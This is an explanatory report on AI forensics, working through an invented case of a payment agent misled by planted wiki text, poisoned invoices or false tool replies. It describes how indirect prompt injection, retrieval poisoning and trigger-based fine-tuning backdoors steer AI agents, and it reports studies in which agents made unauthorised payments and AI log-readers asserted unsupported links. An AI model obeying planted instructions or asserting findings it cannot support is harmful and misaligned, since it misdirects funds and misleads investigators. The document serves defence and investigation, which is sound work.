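# Attributing responsibility after an AI deployment is fed manipulated inputs

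## The question and the steps of an investigation

Companies now let AI systems answer customers, write code and pay bills. These systems act on material that other people supply, such as documents in a database, replies from websites and other programs, and the examples used to train the model for its job. Anyone who can alter that material may be able to change what the system does without breaking into it. A manipulated input is content that someone deliberately altered or planted to make an AI system that reads it, or is trained on it, behave as they want.

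After an AI system fed manipulated inputs has done harm, investigators have to trace the bad output back to the corrupted item, then to the account that supplied it, then to a person, and sometimes to an organisation or a state. These links form the attribution chain. The work belongs to a young field, AI forensics. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, define it as investigation after an incident, with limited access to the system, whose findings must survive a challenge in court or before a regulator. They propose a workflow but call it "a first scaffold, not a validated standard", because they have not tested it on a body of real investigations.

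The definition of a manipulated input includes the word "deliberately", so applying it requires a finding about a person's intent. At the start of an investigation, nobody has made that finding, and the investigator has only a wrong output and some suspect items. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore include harmful behaviour without any attack in their list of possible causes. In such a case, the system worked as its makers built it and nobody interfered, but the output still did damage.

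### An invented payment case

The following case is invented. A company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. An agent is software that prompts a language model repeatedly, acts on the model's replies by calling other programs, and puts the results into the next prompt. One day the agent sends 84,000 euros to a wrong bank account. There are three suspects:

- a page in the company's internal wiki, which 40 people can edit;
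- a bank-details lookup service, which a third party runs;
- the 4,000 past invoices in the agent's fine-tuning data, meaning the examples that trained an existing model further for this particular use. An outside contractor supplied a fifth of them, 800 invoices.

The company is the deployer, the party that uses an AI system in its own operations. Whoever supplied the system is the provider.

Some explanations involve no manipulated input. A colleague may have mistyped a number in the wiki, or an employee may have fallen for ordinary invoice fraud. Microsoft (2026) described one such fraud campaign, in which the sender of over a million emails posed as each target company's chief executive and asked its accounts department for nearly $50,000, attaching a fabricated invoice and a fake email thread. If an employee believed an email like this and "corrected" a supplier's details in the wiki,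 the agent would read false text that a fraudster wrote to fool a person, and the account that edited the page would belong to a victim.

### Where the corruption can enter

Most of these attacks depend on a weakness in language models. As the US National Institute of Standards and Technology explains in its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on AI (NIST, 2025), data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. A sentence in a document can therefore work as a command. In indirect prompt injection, a third party who never talks to the system hides instructions in material that the model was meant to read as data. The person harmed is often the system's legitimate user.

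The wiki page reaches the agent through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system looks up texts in a knowledge database and gives them to the model with the user's question. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes the mechanism. Software converts the question and every stored text into lists of numbers, then picks a fixed number of texts whose lists are closest to the question's. A planted text has to rank high enough for the system to retrieve it and then push the model towards the attacker's answer. In the paper's example, an attacker has inserted texts that name Tim Cook as head of OpenAI, and the system gives his name to a user who asks who runs the company. A false fact like this affects only the questions close to it. If the page contains a hidden instruction instead, the damage can extend to anything the agent has permission to do.

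A planted text often survives in the database, along with an edit history if the wiki keeps one. Proof that the agent read it is more easily lost. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that the assembled prompt, the exact mix of instructions, question and retrieved text that the model received, usually disappears with the request unless someone logged it. The database also changes, so a copy made a week after the payment may not show the page as it was when the agent ran.

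The lookup service's reply is a tool output, which is what an outside program, website or service returns when an agent calls it. An attacker who works through tool outputs may not need access to anything the company owns. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test on a digital bank's assistant. The tester sent a customer 0.02 euros and wrote an instruction in the transfer's description field. Asking the assistant about recent transactions was then enough to make it deliver a phishing message to the customer. A tool can also return a false account number with no instruction in it, which is harder to spot because nothing about the text looks odd. In either case, the trace is the record of the call and the reply. The company has that record only if its software kept the full reply, and the same query may return something different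 the next day.

Attackers already use such methods. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security firm Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In October 2026 the email-security firm Sublime Security described an invoice-fraud campaign that added prompt injection aimed at email agents. Most attempts probably fail. In the public contest behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded. At such low rates an attacker would have reason to try many times, so an investigator should also look for similar planted texts that had no effect.

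Fine-tuning data differ from both in their timing, since a corrupted example changes the model long before the harm occurs. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest form, in which the attacker adds a trigger, such as the letters "cf", to some of the training examples and changes their answers. The trained model then gives the attacker's answer when the trigger appears and otherwise behaves normally. The trigger can also be a whole topic, and some attacks require no change to the input when the model is used. In the payment case, a few bad invoices in the fine-tuning data might have trained the agent to use a particular account whenever one supplier's name appears, so the inputs it received at the time of payment may have contained nothing false.

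Investigators can still follow the data's paper trail. In *FALC*, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) catalogue the traces left at each stage of an AI system's life. For bought or shared data, these include the raw files, access logs, price negotiations, payments and labelling platform records. They judge that existing forensic techniques are enough to establish where a dataset came from, but that new ones are needed to determine how it affected the model.

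Poisoning means planting corrupted items in a knowledge database or in training data. Usage varies, which matters when comparing expert reports. NIST uses the word for both, while Fendley and colleagues reserve it for attacks on training and complain that researchers use it inconsistently even in that narrower sense.

### The attribution chain

In the payment case the chain has four links.

1. **From the output to the item.** Which text or training example led the agent to this bank account? Traceback methods search for candidates. Replay then tests them: the investigator runs the system again from saved records, with an item kept, removed or replaced, and looks at whether the payment changes.
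2. **From the item to the account that supplied it.** Which login edited the wiki page, which customer or employee changed the record at the lookup service, which upload brought in the bad invoices?
3. **From the account to a person.** Who was using that login at that time?
4. **From the person to an organisation or state.** Did anyone direct or pay them?

The first link is hard to establish because causes can combine. The wiki page might contain an instruction to trust a certain field in the lookup service's reply, and the reply might contain the false number. Without either one, the money would have gone to the right place. If instead two planted items would each have been enough, removing one of them changes nothing, and a careless investigator clears both. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for groups of AI agents, where an attacker can spread a harmful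 act over interchangeable agents until none of them is individually decisive, and calls it attribution laundering. An attacker can do the same with planted documents.

Usually, no single party can follow the whole chain. The company can read its own wiki logs and call records, the lookup service holds the history of its database, the contractor knows who prepared the 800 invoices, and the provider may be the only one with access to the model's internals. Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that the shortest-lived evidence exists only if someone was already recording it, while the most durable evidence, such as training data and model files, usually sits with the provider, out of reach of the party that first noticed the harm. In their constructed example, a financial assistant makes an unauthorised transaction. From the same incident, the provider reaches a high-confidence finding that the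 fine-tuning data was poisoned, the deploying firm reaches a medium-confidence finding about the deployment, and an outside regulator reaches only a low-confidence finding. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) makes a similar point about tracing a hostile agent to its operator. The attacked service's operator can see the traffic and the source accounts, but these identify neither the company behind the model nor the customer who ran it.

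Police may identify a person faster by tracing the 84,000 euros than by examining the AI system, because the receiving bank has the account holder's name on file. But the account holder may be a hired go-between, and receiving the money does not show that this person altered a wiki page.

### Hashes, signatures and false positives

A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one digit of an account number gives a different one. Suppose the company had hashed all 4,000 invoices on arrival and kept the hashes where nobody could alter them. Investigators could now hash the invoices again and compare the values to find any that had changed since. The comparison would not identify who changed an invoice, or show whether an unchanged invoice was already false when it arrived.

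A digital signature links a file to the holder of a secret key. The signer keeps the secret key and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the secret key with the file's hash to make the signature, which anyone can check with the public key. A valid signature on the lookup service's reply shows that someone with the service's secret key signed exactly that reply. The account number in the reply may still be wrong, and someone may have stolen the key.

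Logs built on these techniques can still be incomplete. Sardianos and colleagues point out that a tamper-evident log can prove that nobody altered its entries, but not that every event was recorded.

The false positive rate is the share of clean items that a method wrongly flags. Suppose a method for finding poisoned invoices has a false positive rate of 2%, and 10 of 4,000 invoices are poisoned. The method will flag about 80 clean invoices, so even if it also catches all 10 poisoned ones, only one in nine flagged invoices is poisoned. The false positive rate therefore does not give the chance that a flagged invoice is clean. That chance also depends on how many invoices are poisoned, which the investigator does not know.

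Detection rules can catch innocent items. One rule at Microsoft (2026) searched emails for invisible characters that attackers use to hide instructions from human readers. The flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales triggered the naive form of the rule because they contain the same characters.

### Cause, supply, intent and payment

People often conflate four questions when they discuss who is "responsible": what caused the output, who supplied the item, who intended the harm, and who must pay. In the payment case, each question could have a different answer. For example, the wiki page caused the payment, the false text came from an employee's account, and an outsider who had stolen the employee's password intended the theft. The company bears the loss because it can't recover the money from the outsider and no contract shifts the cost to anyone else.

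Research papers add to the confusion. Zhang and colleagues call their method "responsibility attribution", but it produces a list of texts, not people. It also assumes that poisoning caused the wrong answer. Sardianos and colleagues separate the questions of what happened, what caused it and who is answerable, and hold that each has its own standard of evidence. They also write that regulators and courts require only the third, which seems too strong, because a tribunal will rarely hold anyone answerable for a loss without some finding about its cause.

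Intent is the hardest thing to establish from technical evidence. In February 2026, hits jumped on a Microsoft rule that looked for invisible characters in emails. The rule was meant to find prompt injection, but the emails turned out to be finance-themed phishing, and the senders were using the characters to get past email filters. Staeves and colleagues conclude that investigators can also rarely tell from a trained model's behaviour alone whether someone put a property there on purpose or whether it emerged by accident in training.

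Compensation need not depend on proving intent. A contractor who passed on 800 invoices without checking them might owe damages for carelessness, even if nobody finds out who altered them. The claimant would still have to show that those invoices led to the payment. Sardianos and colleagues note the withdrawal of a European proposal that would have had courts presume this connection unless the defendant rebutted it.

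The links from output to item and from item to account are technical findings. Another expert with the same records can repeat the replay, recompute the hashes, check the signatures and dispute the error rates. The link from account to person combines technical evidence, such as login times and device records, with a judgement that a particular employee was at the keyboard and had not shared or lost the password. Whether the person acted for an organisation or a state, whether they meant harm and who must pay are all judgements about people, with the technical findings used as evidence. Staeves and colleagues stress that without a causal link from the system's action to what triggered it, nobody can attribute that action to a person. How convincing the rest must be depends on the proceeding, and the company could drop the contractor on a suspicion that would never support a criminal conviction.

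## Keeping and securing the records an investigator will need

Another expert can repeat a replay or check a signature only if someone kept the records of the run. Most agent software keeps some records because developers need them to find bugs, but these rarely make good evidence. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) reviewed the documentation of eleven tracing tools in June 2026. None could show whether someone had altered a stored record, and none could reconstruct a past run from what it had stored.

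### What to save for each run

An agent run depends on a model, a prompt, several tools and a changing set of documents, each with its own versions. A provider can also change a hosted model, meaning one that runs on the provider's computers, without telling its customers. When the output is wrong, Seyedkazemi Ardebili observes, every one of these parts is a suspect, and no part's own log is enough to clear the others. The company in the payment case would need these records from the moment of the payment:

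| Record | In the payment case | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request and the login it came from | "Pay invoice 118", from a clerk in accounts | Whether the wrong number came from the company's own staff |
| Each retrieved text in full, with its document version and hash | The wiki passage as the agent received it | What the agent read, and which edit of the page it came from |
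| Each tool call with its exact arguments and the full reply | The query to the lookup service and the answer | Whether the service returned the false number |
| The complete prompt, the model version and its settings | Instructions, request and passages in their original order | Whether a later replay uses the same system |
| Identities and permissions | The agent's own account, its payment limit, any human approver | Who or what was able to authorise the transfer |
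| The time and order of every step | The lookup, then the payment | Which records came early enough to influence the payment |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that saves eight fields for each action. It stores the action the model proposed separately from the command that ran, since intervening software can change or block a proposal. The other fields cover the effects, the automatic checks, any human approval, the texts and tool replies the agent used, the code versions, and any other agent that delegated the task. The paper recommends a digital signature that ties each approval to the specific action, because a name in a log doesn't prove that the person approved it.

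Records of blocked actions are also worth keeping. *Pollard* (2026) describes a recorder that stores each blocked attempt alongside the actions that went ahead. A payment blocked the week before an incident may show when a planted text first reached the agent.

Researchers disagree about whether to save the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models, it raises privacy problems, and some providers' contracts may forbid logging it. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, would save a structured account of what the agent reports it intended and concluded. They check that account against tool calls intercepted by separate software and score how well the two match. An investigator would probably want the account if it exists, filed as the agent's statement rather than as a record of what happened.

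### How a log can reveal tampering

The company that keeps the log may also be a party to the dispute, and an employee or intruder may want to rewrite it. A hash chain makes such changes visible because each entry's hash covers both the entry's content and the previous entry's hash. For the first entry, the software uses a fixed starting value in place of a previous hash, as in the simple log that *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) presents.

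The example below uses a toy hash that a reader can check by hand. The starting value is 1. Each step multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the entry's number, and keeps the last three digits.

| Entry | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clerk asks the agent to pay invoice 118 | 118 | 7 × 1 + 118 = 125 | 125 |
| 2. Lookup service returns an account ending in 402 | 402 | 7 × 125 + 402 = 1,277 | 277 |
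| 3. Agent pays 84 thousand euros | 84 | 7 × 277 + 84 = 2,023 | 023 |
| 4. Bank confirms with code 650 | 650 | 7 × 23 + 650 = 811 | 811 |

Suppose someone later changes 402 to 519 in entry 2 to make it look as if the service had returned the right account. The hash of entry 2 is now 394, but the log still holds 277. If the forger overwrites 277 with 394, the hash of entry 3 changes from 023 to 842. The forger has to replace every later hash, and the chain then ends in 544 instead of 811.

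Someone who controls the whole log can do that. *aiAuthZ* (2026) points out that only a hash stored outside the log can expose a complete rewrite. If the company had sent 811 to an outside party on the day of the payment, the rewritten log's different final hash would expose the forgery. A forger could quickly find a different entry with the same three-digit hash. Real systems use longer hashes such as SHA-256, which has about 78 decimal digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find such a match for it.

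To check a plain chain from the start, an outsider needs every entry, including ones that have nothing to do with the dispute. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software combines the hashes in pairs and keeps combining the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. With the same toy rule, 125 and 277 give 152 (7 × 125 + 277 = 1,152), 023 and 811 give 972, and 152 and 972 give a root of 036. To prove that entry 2 was in the log, the company provides entry 2 and the hashes 125 and 972. The other side computes 277, then 152, then 036, and compares that with the root it received earlier, without seeing the clerk's request or the bank's confirmation.

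Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to such a proof. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a proof from a log of 80 million events took 3 kilobytes. The same structure can prove that today's log extends last month's, so the company can't show one history to the bank and another to the police.

Bindschaedler and colleagues compared places to keep the root. They think storage that nobody can overwrite is good enough for internal audits. Two firms that agree on a trusted third party in advance can use a timestamping service, which signs a hash together with the time. A public blockchain becomes worth its cost when the parties never agreed on whom to trust. Their recorder added only about 48 microseconds per action, and posting one root for every 100 actions cost only $2.30 per 100,000 actions. In tests on synthetic logs, the recorder caught every edit, deletion, reordering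 and split history with no false alarms, as expected from the mathematics.

These measures protect entries only after the recorder has written them. If an intruder controls the machine when the payment happens, the recorder may write "account ending in 519" from the start, and every later check will pass. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot guarantee the accuracy of entries written after a takeover. Posting roots more often limits how much recent history the intruder can rewrite, but does not prevent new false entries. Signatures have the same weakness. Seyedkazemi Ardebili notes that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record, and that no later check will detect it.

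Chat assistants are also difficult to log because users edit messages, restart conversations from an earlier point and delete them. *VCT* (2026) argues that a linear chain of entries doesn't represent these legitimate branches and deletions, so a chat product's log has to record them as separate events.

### Recording from outside the agent, and graphs of a run

A second log, recorded outside the agent's own software, is a partial defence against an agent log that is incomplete or false. Software in the operating system can record each program the agent starts, each file it opens and each network connection it makes. If a planted instruction made the agent run a script, this log could show that the script ran even if the agent's own software recorded nothing. An intruder would also have to falsify both logs consistently.

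A low-level log records actions without their context. The operating system's record of a deleted file, for example, looks the same whether the agent carried out the user's wish or followed a poisoned document (Li, Zhang and colleagues, *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, 2026). Records can also be incomplete. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder captured every expected model call and tool call in ten test scenarios, but on average only 65% of the types of evidence each scenario called for.

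Investigators can combine these logs into a graph of the run, with points for texts, tools, decisions and actions, and arrows showing what fed into what. Li and colleagues put lasting parts such as models, tools and stored memory in one layer and the events of the run in another. Their procedure starts at a suspicious point, follows the arrows backward to possible sources and forward to consequences, and then checks permissions and origins along the path. In the payment case, searching backward from the transfer leads to the wiki passage and the lookup reply. Searching forward from that reply might turn up three more payments to the wrong account that nobody has noticed.

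Li and colleagues pose six audit questions, such as where a risk entered and what triggered the harmful act. They rate their graph as sufficient to answer all six fully, and ordinary logs as insufficient to answer any of them fully. They tested the graph on only four attack scenarios of their own, so these ratings are best read as describing what they designed it to do. An arrow from the wiki passage to the payment can show that the passage was in the prompt before the agent paid. Investigators would need traceback and replay to test whether the passage caused the payment.

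### When the link between an identifier and a record is missing

Agents often cite their sources by short labels such as "in-3". A binding is a preserved link between such a label and the exact record it refers to. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied what AI readers do with logs without these bindings.

Their logs came from AgentDojo Banking, a simulated bank for testing agents against prompt injection. Three models (GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) had carried out banking tasks with instructions to list, before each tool call, the inputs they relied on. The researchers took 96 saved runs, half from an attack condition and half without attacks. They applied a fixed rule to each run to select one action and one value, such as the account number in a transfer, and found a suitable value in 64 runs across 13 tasks.

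Two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then read the logs as an investigator's assistant might. They had to state whether the value appeared in the user's request, which earlier records contained it, and which of those records the agent had cited. In one case, the agent read a bill, sent money to the account number on it, and cited "in-3". The log shows that the bill contained the number, but it shows that "in-3" refers to the bill only if it includes a table linking identifiers to records. Without that table, the correct answer about the citation is that the evidence is insufficient, even if the bill is the obvious guess.

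In 28 of the 64 cases, the answer about citations depended on the table. The readers did as follows in those 28:

| Reader | Table supplied? | Supported findings | Correct refusals to decide | Unsupported assertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | No | 0 | 2 | 26, of which 22 were correct guesses |
| Sonnet | Yes | 24 | 0 | 4 |
| Luna | No | 0 | 7 | 21, of which 12 were correct guesses |
| Luna | Yes | 21 | 0 | 5 |

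Even without the table, Sonnet read the logs accurately, finding every earlier record that contained the value in all 64 cases. Its errors were 26 assertions of a link that the records it had did not show. A test that only compared its answers with the full records would have marked 22 of these assertions correct. In a dispute, the other side would ask for the record behind each assertion, and Sonnet's records would not contain one.

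Across the 64 cases, the table raised the number of answers justified by the evidence from 26 to 49 for Sonnet and from 38 to 49 for Luna. Agreement with the full records rose much less, from 46 to 49 and from 43 to 49 respectively. So the table's main effect was to replace lucky guesses with findings that someone could check. With each task weighted equally, the gain in justified answers was about 32 percentage points for Sonnet (interval 15 to 51) and 14 for Luna (0.3 to 30), so Luna's gain is much less certain.

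Two other remedies did not work well. Random labels in place of "in-3" cut Luna's unsupported assertions from 21 to 14 but left Sonnet's at 26. Comparing the answers of two readers would also miss some unsupported assertions, because in 11 cases both models made the same one and it happened to be right. A simple program that matched text and looked up identifiers answered correctly, or correctly declined to answer, in all 64 cases, with or without the table. Even with the table, each AI reader gave 15 answers that the evidence did not justify.

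In the wider set of 694 completed runs behind the study, fixed rules classed 23 as incidents, in which the agent did something unauthorised. Only 3 of the 23 had a recorded link from the harmful action to a relevant earlier input, and all 3 came from GPT-5.4 mini. At least 5 of the 23 happened in runs where no attack text reached the agent, so an unauthorised payment does not by itself show that anyone manipulated an input. Yun and colleagues also tried removing a suspect input in the one case that qualified for the test. The harmful action did not recur in two reruns without the input, but it did not recur in two unchanged reruns either, so the test could not show whether the input had caused it.

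The study used a simulated bank and no human investigators, and the researchers removed the table themselves, so the results don't show how often companies lose such links. An agent's citation is also only its own statement about its sources. Still, the advice to save the bindings during the run seems sound, because nobody can reliably rebuild them afterwards.

### AI tools that read logs for investigators

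A busy company's logs are too long for people to read, so several groups have built AI systems to read them. The best measurements of these systems come from ordinary computer intrusions. *OCR-APT* (Aly, Mansour and Youssef, 2025) trained a detector on logs of normal activity, then used a language model to turn the activity the detector flagged into an account of the attack. The detector's average F1 score was 0.96, where 1 would mean it missed nothing and raised no false alarms.

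The published reports were weaker than the detection. In *Know the Normal, Track the Attack*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) found routine maintenance described as espionage in those reports. In one dataset, the model had labeled a standard command that lists open files as reconnaissance and possible data theft. Their own system, ANCHOR, gives the language model a description of normal activity on the machines and a running summary of the case. On that dataset, ANCHOR recovered 14 of 16 known traces of the attack, while OCR-APT recovered 7 with the same language model. But ANCHOR placed only 6 of the 16 in the right stage of the attack, compared with 4 for OCR-APT. On one set of Android logs, ANCHOR recovered only 3 of 14 traces.

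ANCHOR's first step, which picks out suspicious 15-minute windows, also raises many false alarms. In total across six datasets, it flagged 48 of the 51 windows with attack activity and 36 of the 1,203 without. The false positive rate was only 3%, but 43% of the flagged windows had no attack activity. An investigator can use such a list to decide where to look first, but not as a finding.

Neither system was designed for manipulated inputs. Zheng and colleagues assume that nobody manipulates the language model that reads the logs. In the payment case, the log may contain the planted instruction word for word, and an AI reader could obey it just as the payment agent did. A cautious investigator would give the AI reader no tools and no ability to alter records. A separate program should confirm that each record the AI reader cites exists, contains the value in question and has the claimed binding.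 Simple questions may not require an AI reader. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, searches of labelled fields for blocked actions returned only relevant entries, while about one in 77 of the entries returned by a plain text search was relevant.

### What to copy first after an incident

Correcting the wiki page, restarting the agent and carrying on can each destroy evidence, but many companies will instinctively do all three after the wrong payment. Some records last much longer than others, so it makes sense to start with the ones that disappear first. Several people can work on the list at once.

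1. **The running agent and its short-lived logs.** Block further payments without restarting the software, because its memory may hold recent prompts and tool replies. Switch off automatic deletion and export the logs.
2. **Web pages and tool replies.** Save the page's raw code, its address and the time. A screenshot loses hidden text, which is where an attacker is likely to put an instruction. Repeat the query to the lookup service from the agent's account and from another one, since a server can give different callers different answers. Either may have changed since the agent read it.
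3. **The hosted model.** Write down the exact version and settings, ask the provider how long that version will remain available, and run the important replays early. Run each one many times, because the same input can give different outputs even at fixed settings.
4. **Records that other parties hold.** Ask the bank, the lookup service, the model provider and the contractor in writing to preserve login records, change histories and request logs. Some may delete them on a schedule within weeks.
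5. **The knowledge database.** Copy the texts, their edit history and the index that the retrieval software searched, before anyone corrects the page.
6. **The fine-tuning data and the fine-tuned model.** These usually last longest, but a routine retraining may overwrite them.

Anyone who copies the records should hash the copy immediately, note the time and method, store one copy securely and work on another. Courts have their own rules on certified copies of logs, and an undocumented copy can cause problems there.

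Stored replies can also allow a limited replay after a provider withdraws a hosted model. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder can feed an agent the model's recorded replies instead of calling the model again. All ten test scenarios ran without a live model call, but only two of ten workloads that used tools ran to the end, because the recorder did not yet supply the stored tool replies. Such a replay reconstructs what happened, but to find out what the agent would have done without the wiki page, investigators need a fresh answer from the same model, which they cannot get once it is withdrawn.

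### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require some companies to keep logs, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk. The law firm Cooley gives as examples systems used in employment, education, law enforcement, credit and insurance, and AI safety components in products such as toys and medical devices. An agent that pays suppliers probably falls outside these groups, so the company in the payment case would have no logging duty under the Act.

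The duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were late.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses that Annex III of the Act lists, such as recruitment or credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the EU safety laws that Annex I lists | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

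Under the Future of Life Institute's text of the same regulation, known as the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act covers systems already in use on those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

Article 12, in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Act, requires high-risk systems to be able to automatically record events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system's operation, throughout the system's lifetime. The article sets a minimum list of fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance: the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. It doesn't mention retrieved texts, complete prompts, bindings or protection against tampering. A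 company could probably satisfy it with logs that are of little use for tracing a planted document.

Providers must keep these logs for at least six months under Article 19, in Mishcon de Reya's edition of the Act. Deployers have the same duty under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*. Both duties cover only logs under the party's control, and financial institutions follow the record-keeping rules of financial services law. Six months may be enough for a planted web page, but it is short for fine-tuning data, where a poisoned example can sit in a model for a year before anyone uses the trigger. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that mid-sized companies often can't prove that their retention policy covers the AI system in question, so having a written policy may not help.

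Two other provisions protect evidence after an incident. Under Article 73, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, a provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This article has applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably has little practical effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply, in December 2027 at the earliest. The 2026 regulation also lets the EU's AI Office order companies to retain data and documents. That power mainly concerns systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model.

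### The conflict with privacy rules

The records that help an investigator most are full of personal data, such as names, bank details and private messages. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. The AI Act leaves that law intact, and its six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise. Data protection law allows companies to keep what they need for legal claims, which helps once there is a dispute but is unlikely to justify keeping every prompt for years in case one arises.

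Some designs reduce the conflict. The recorder of Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypts each entry with its own key, so a company can open three entries out of a thousand for an auditor and keep the rest closed. The protection fails if a court orders the company to hand over the key from which the software derives all the others in a batch. In *aiAuthZ*, the software erases the encrypted content of old entries but keeps their hashes, so the chain still passes its checks. The log remains proof that a decision took place and of what its outcome was, although nobody can read the content.

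The surviving hashes can help investigators identify deleted text. Suppose the company erased the wiki passage from its agent log but kept the passage's hash. If the wiki still has its edit history, investigators can hash the same passage in each old version until one matches, which identifies the text the agent read. Anyone else with the log could use the same method to confirm a guess at a deleted bank account number, so the hashes may themselves count as personal data.

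## Finding the planted text among retrieved documents and tool outputs

Once the records are safe, investigators can trace the bad output to the item that caused it, which is the first link of the attribution chain. If the log holds the complete prompt, the item is probably among a few dozen passages and tool replies, but otherwise it could be anywhere in a database of millions of texts. Most of the methods below return a suspect even when nothing was planted, so investigators should first check whether an ordinary error would explain the output.

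### Telling an attack from an ordinary error

AI systems that look up documents make many mistakes even when no one has tampered with their inputs. Before attacking their test systems, Zhang and colleagues found that the systems answered between 80% and 94% of questions correctly, depending on the question set.

Some of these errors come from the model itself. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking the model the same question without any retrieved text. If it gives the same wrong answer, the documents probably didn't cause the error. They tried this on 100 ordinary errors from each dataset and correctly recognised 97% of them. The test would work differently in the payment case, because a general-purpose model could not have learned a supplier's account number. If the agent still picks the wrong account without the wiki page or the lookup reply in its prompt, and the clerk's request didn't mention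 the number, the agent probably learned it in fine-tuning. Tracing training examples takes different methods.

Other errors come from documents that are wrong but were not planted. Google's AI search summaries once advised a user to add glue to pizza sauce to make the cheese stick, based on a joke comment on Reddit. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) use this case in *TracLLM* to show that their method can find the text responsible for an error. The comment did cause the error, but the person who wrote it was not trying to manipulate an AI system.

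European bank account numbers (IBANs) contain two check digits, which expose any single mistyped digit and about 99% of other random errors. If the bank accepted a wrong number, it is therefore unlikely to be a typing error. Someone may still have pasted in another supplier's details by accident or believed a fraudulent email.

A passage that gives orders to an AI is harder to explain innocently, and several detectors look for such passages. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIShield*, compared eight existing detectors with their own. PIShield runs the text through an open model and takes the model's internal state after the last word. A simple classifier, trained on 10,000 clean and 10,000 contaminated texts, then decides whether that state indicates an embedded instruction. The averages for five of the detectors were:

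| Detector | Clean inputs wrongly flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 40.3% | 8.7% |
| DataSentinel | 33.6% | 10.4% |
| PromptArmor | 1.3% | 45.9% |
| PIGuard | 0.7% | 70.2% |
| PIShield | 0.5% | 1.4% |

DataSentinel flagged every clean document in the two test sets with long documents. All of these tools look for instructions, so a false account number with no instruction around it would go undetected. They may also do worse on business documents than they did in the table, because Zou and colleagues took their clean texts from standard language benchmarks, whereas a genuine invoice contains instructions about whom to pay and when.

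The complaint can also be false. Zhang and colleagues warn that someone could report a correct answer as wrong to get genuine documents deleted, and they recommend that a person review each case. Comparing the complaint with the log would catch a crude attempt.

### Replaying with one text removed or kept

If the log holds the prompt, investigators can rerun the model with parts of the prompt removed. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so software can calculate how likely the model was to produce the recorded output from each version of the prompt. When a provider hides these probabilities, investigators can instead run each version many times and count how often the bad output recurs.

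There are two simple ways to score a text:

- remove-one score = P(bad output with all texts) − P(bad output with all texts except this one)
- keep-one score = P(bad output with this text alone)

Each score fails in a situation that the other handles. Suppose an attacker has planted two texts, and the bad output is either certain or impossible. The table's last column shows a third score, the Shapley value.

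| Situation | Remove-one score of each text | Keep-one score of each text | Shapley value of each text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either text is enough on its own | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| The output needs both texts | 1 | 0 | ½ |

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint gain among the players. To calculate it for texts in a prompt, an investigator adds them one at a time and records how much each one raises the probability of the bad output. A text's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders. When there are two texts and both are necessary, whichever is added second gets the whole rise. If either is enough, whichever is added first gets it. Each text comes first in half of the orders, so the two have equal Shapley values in both cases.

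Wang and colleagues measured how badly the simple scores can fail. They planted an instruction five times in documents that averaged between 10,600 and 18,400 words, split each document into 100-word passages, and used each method to select five passages. Only 17% to 21% of the passages selected by remove-one replay contained any of the instruction, because the other four copies were still there after each removal. For keep-one replay, the share was 94% to 98%. But when the bad output depended on two different planted texts together, keep-one replay found only 14% of the planted passages.

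Both situations could arise in the payment case, so an investigator who tries only one kind of replay could rule out both the wiki page and the lookup reply.

Shapley values take a lot of computation, since even ten texts can be arranged in 3.6 million orders. Software therefore samples some orders at random. With 20 sampled orders, Wang and colleagues needed over an hour for each output from their longest documents.

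### TracLLM and AttnTrace

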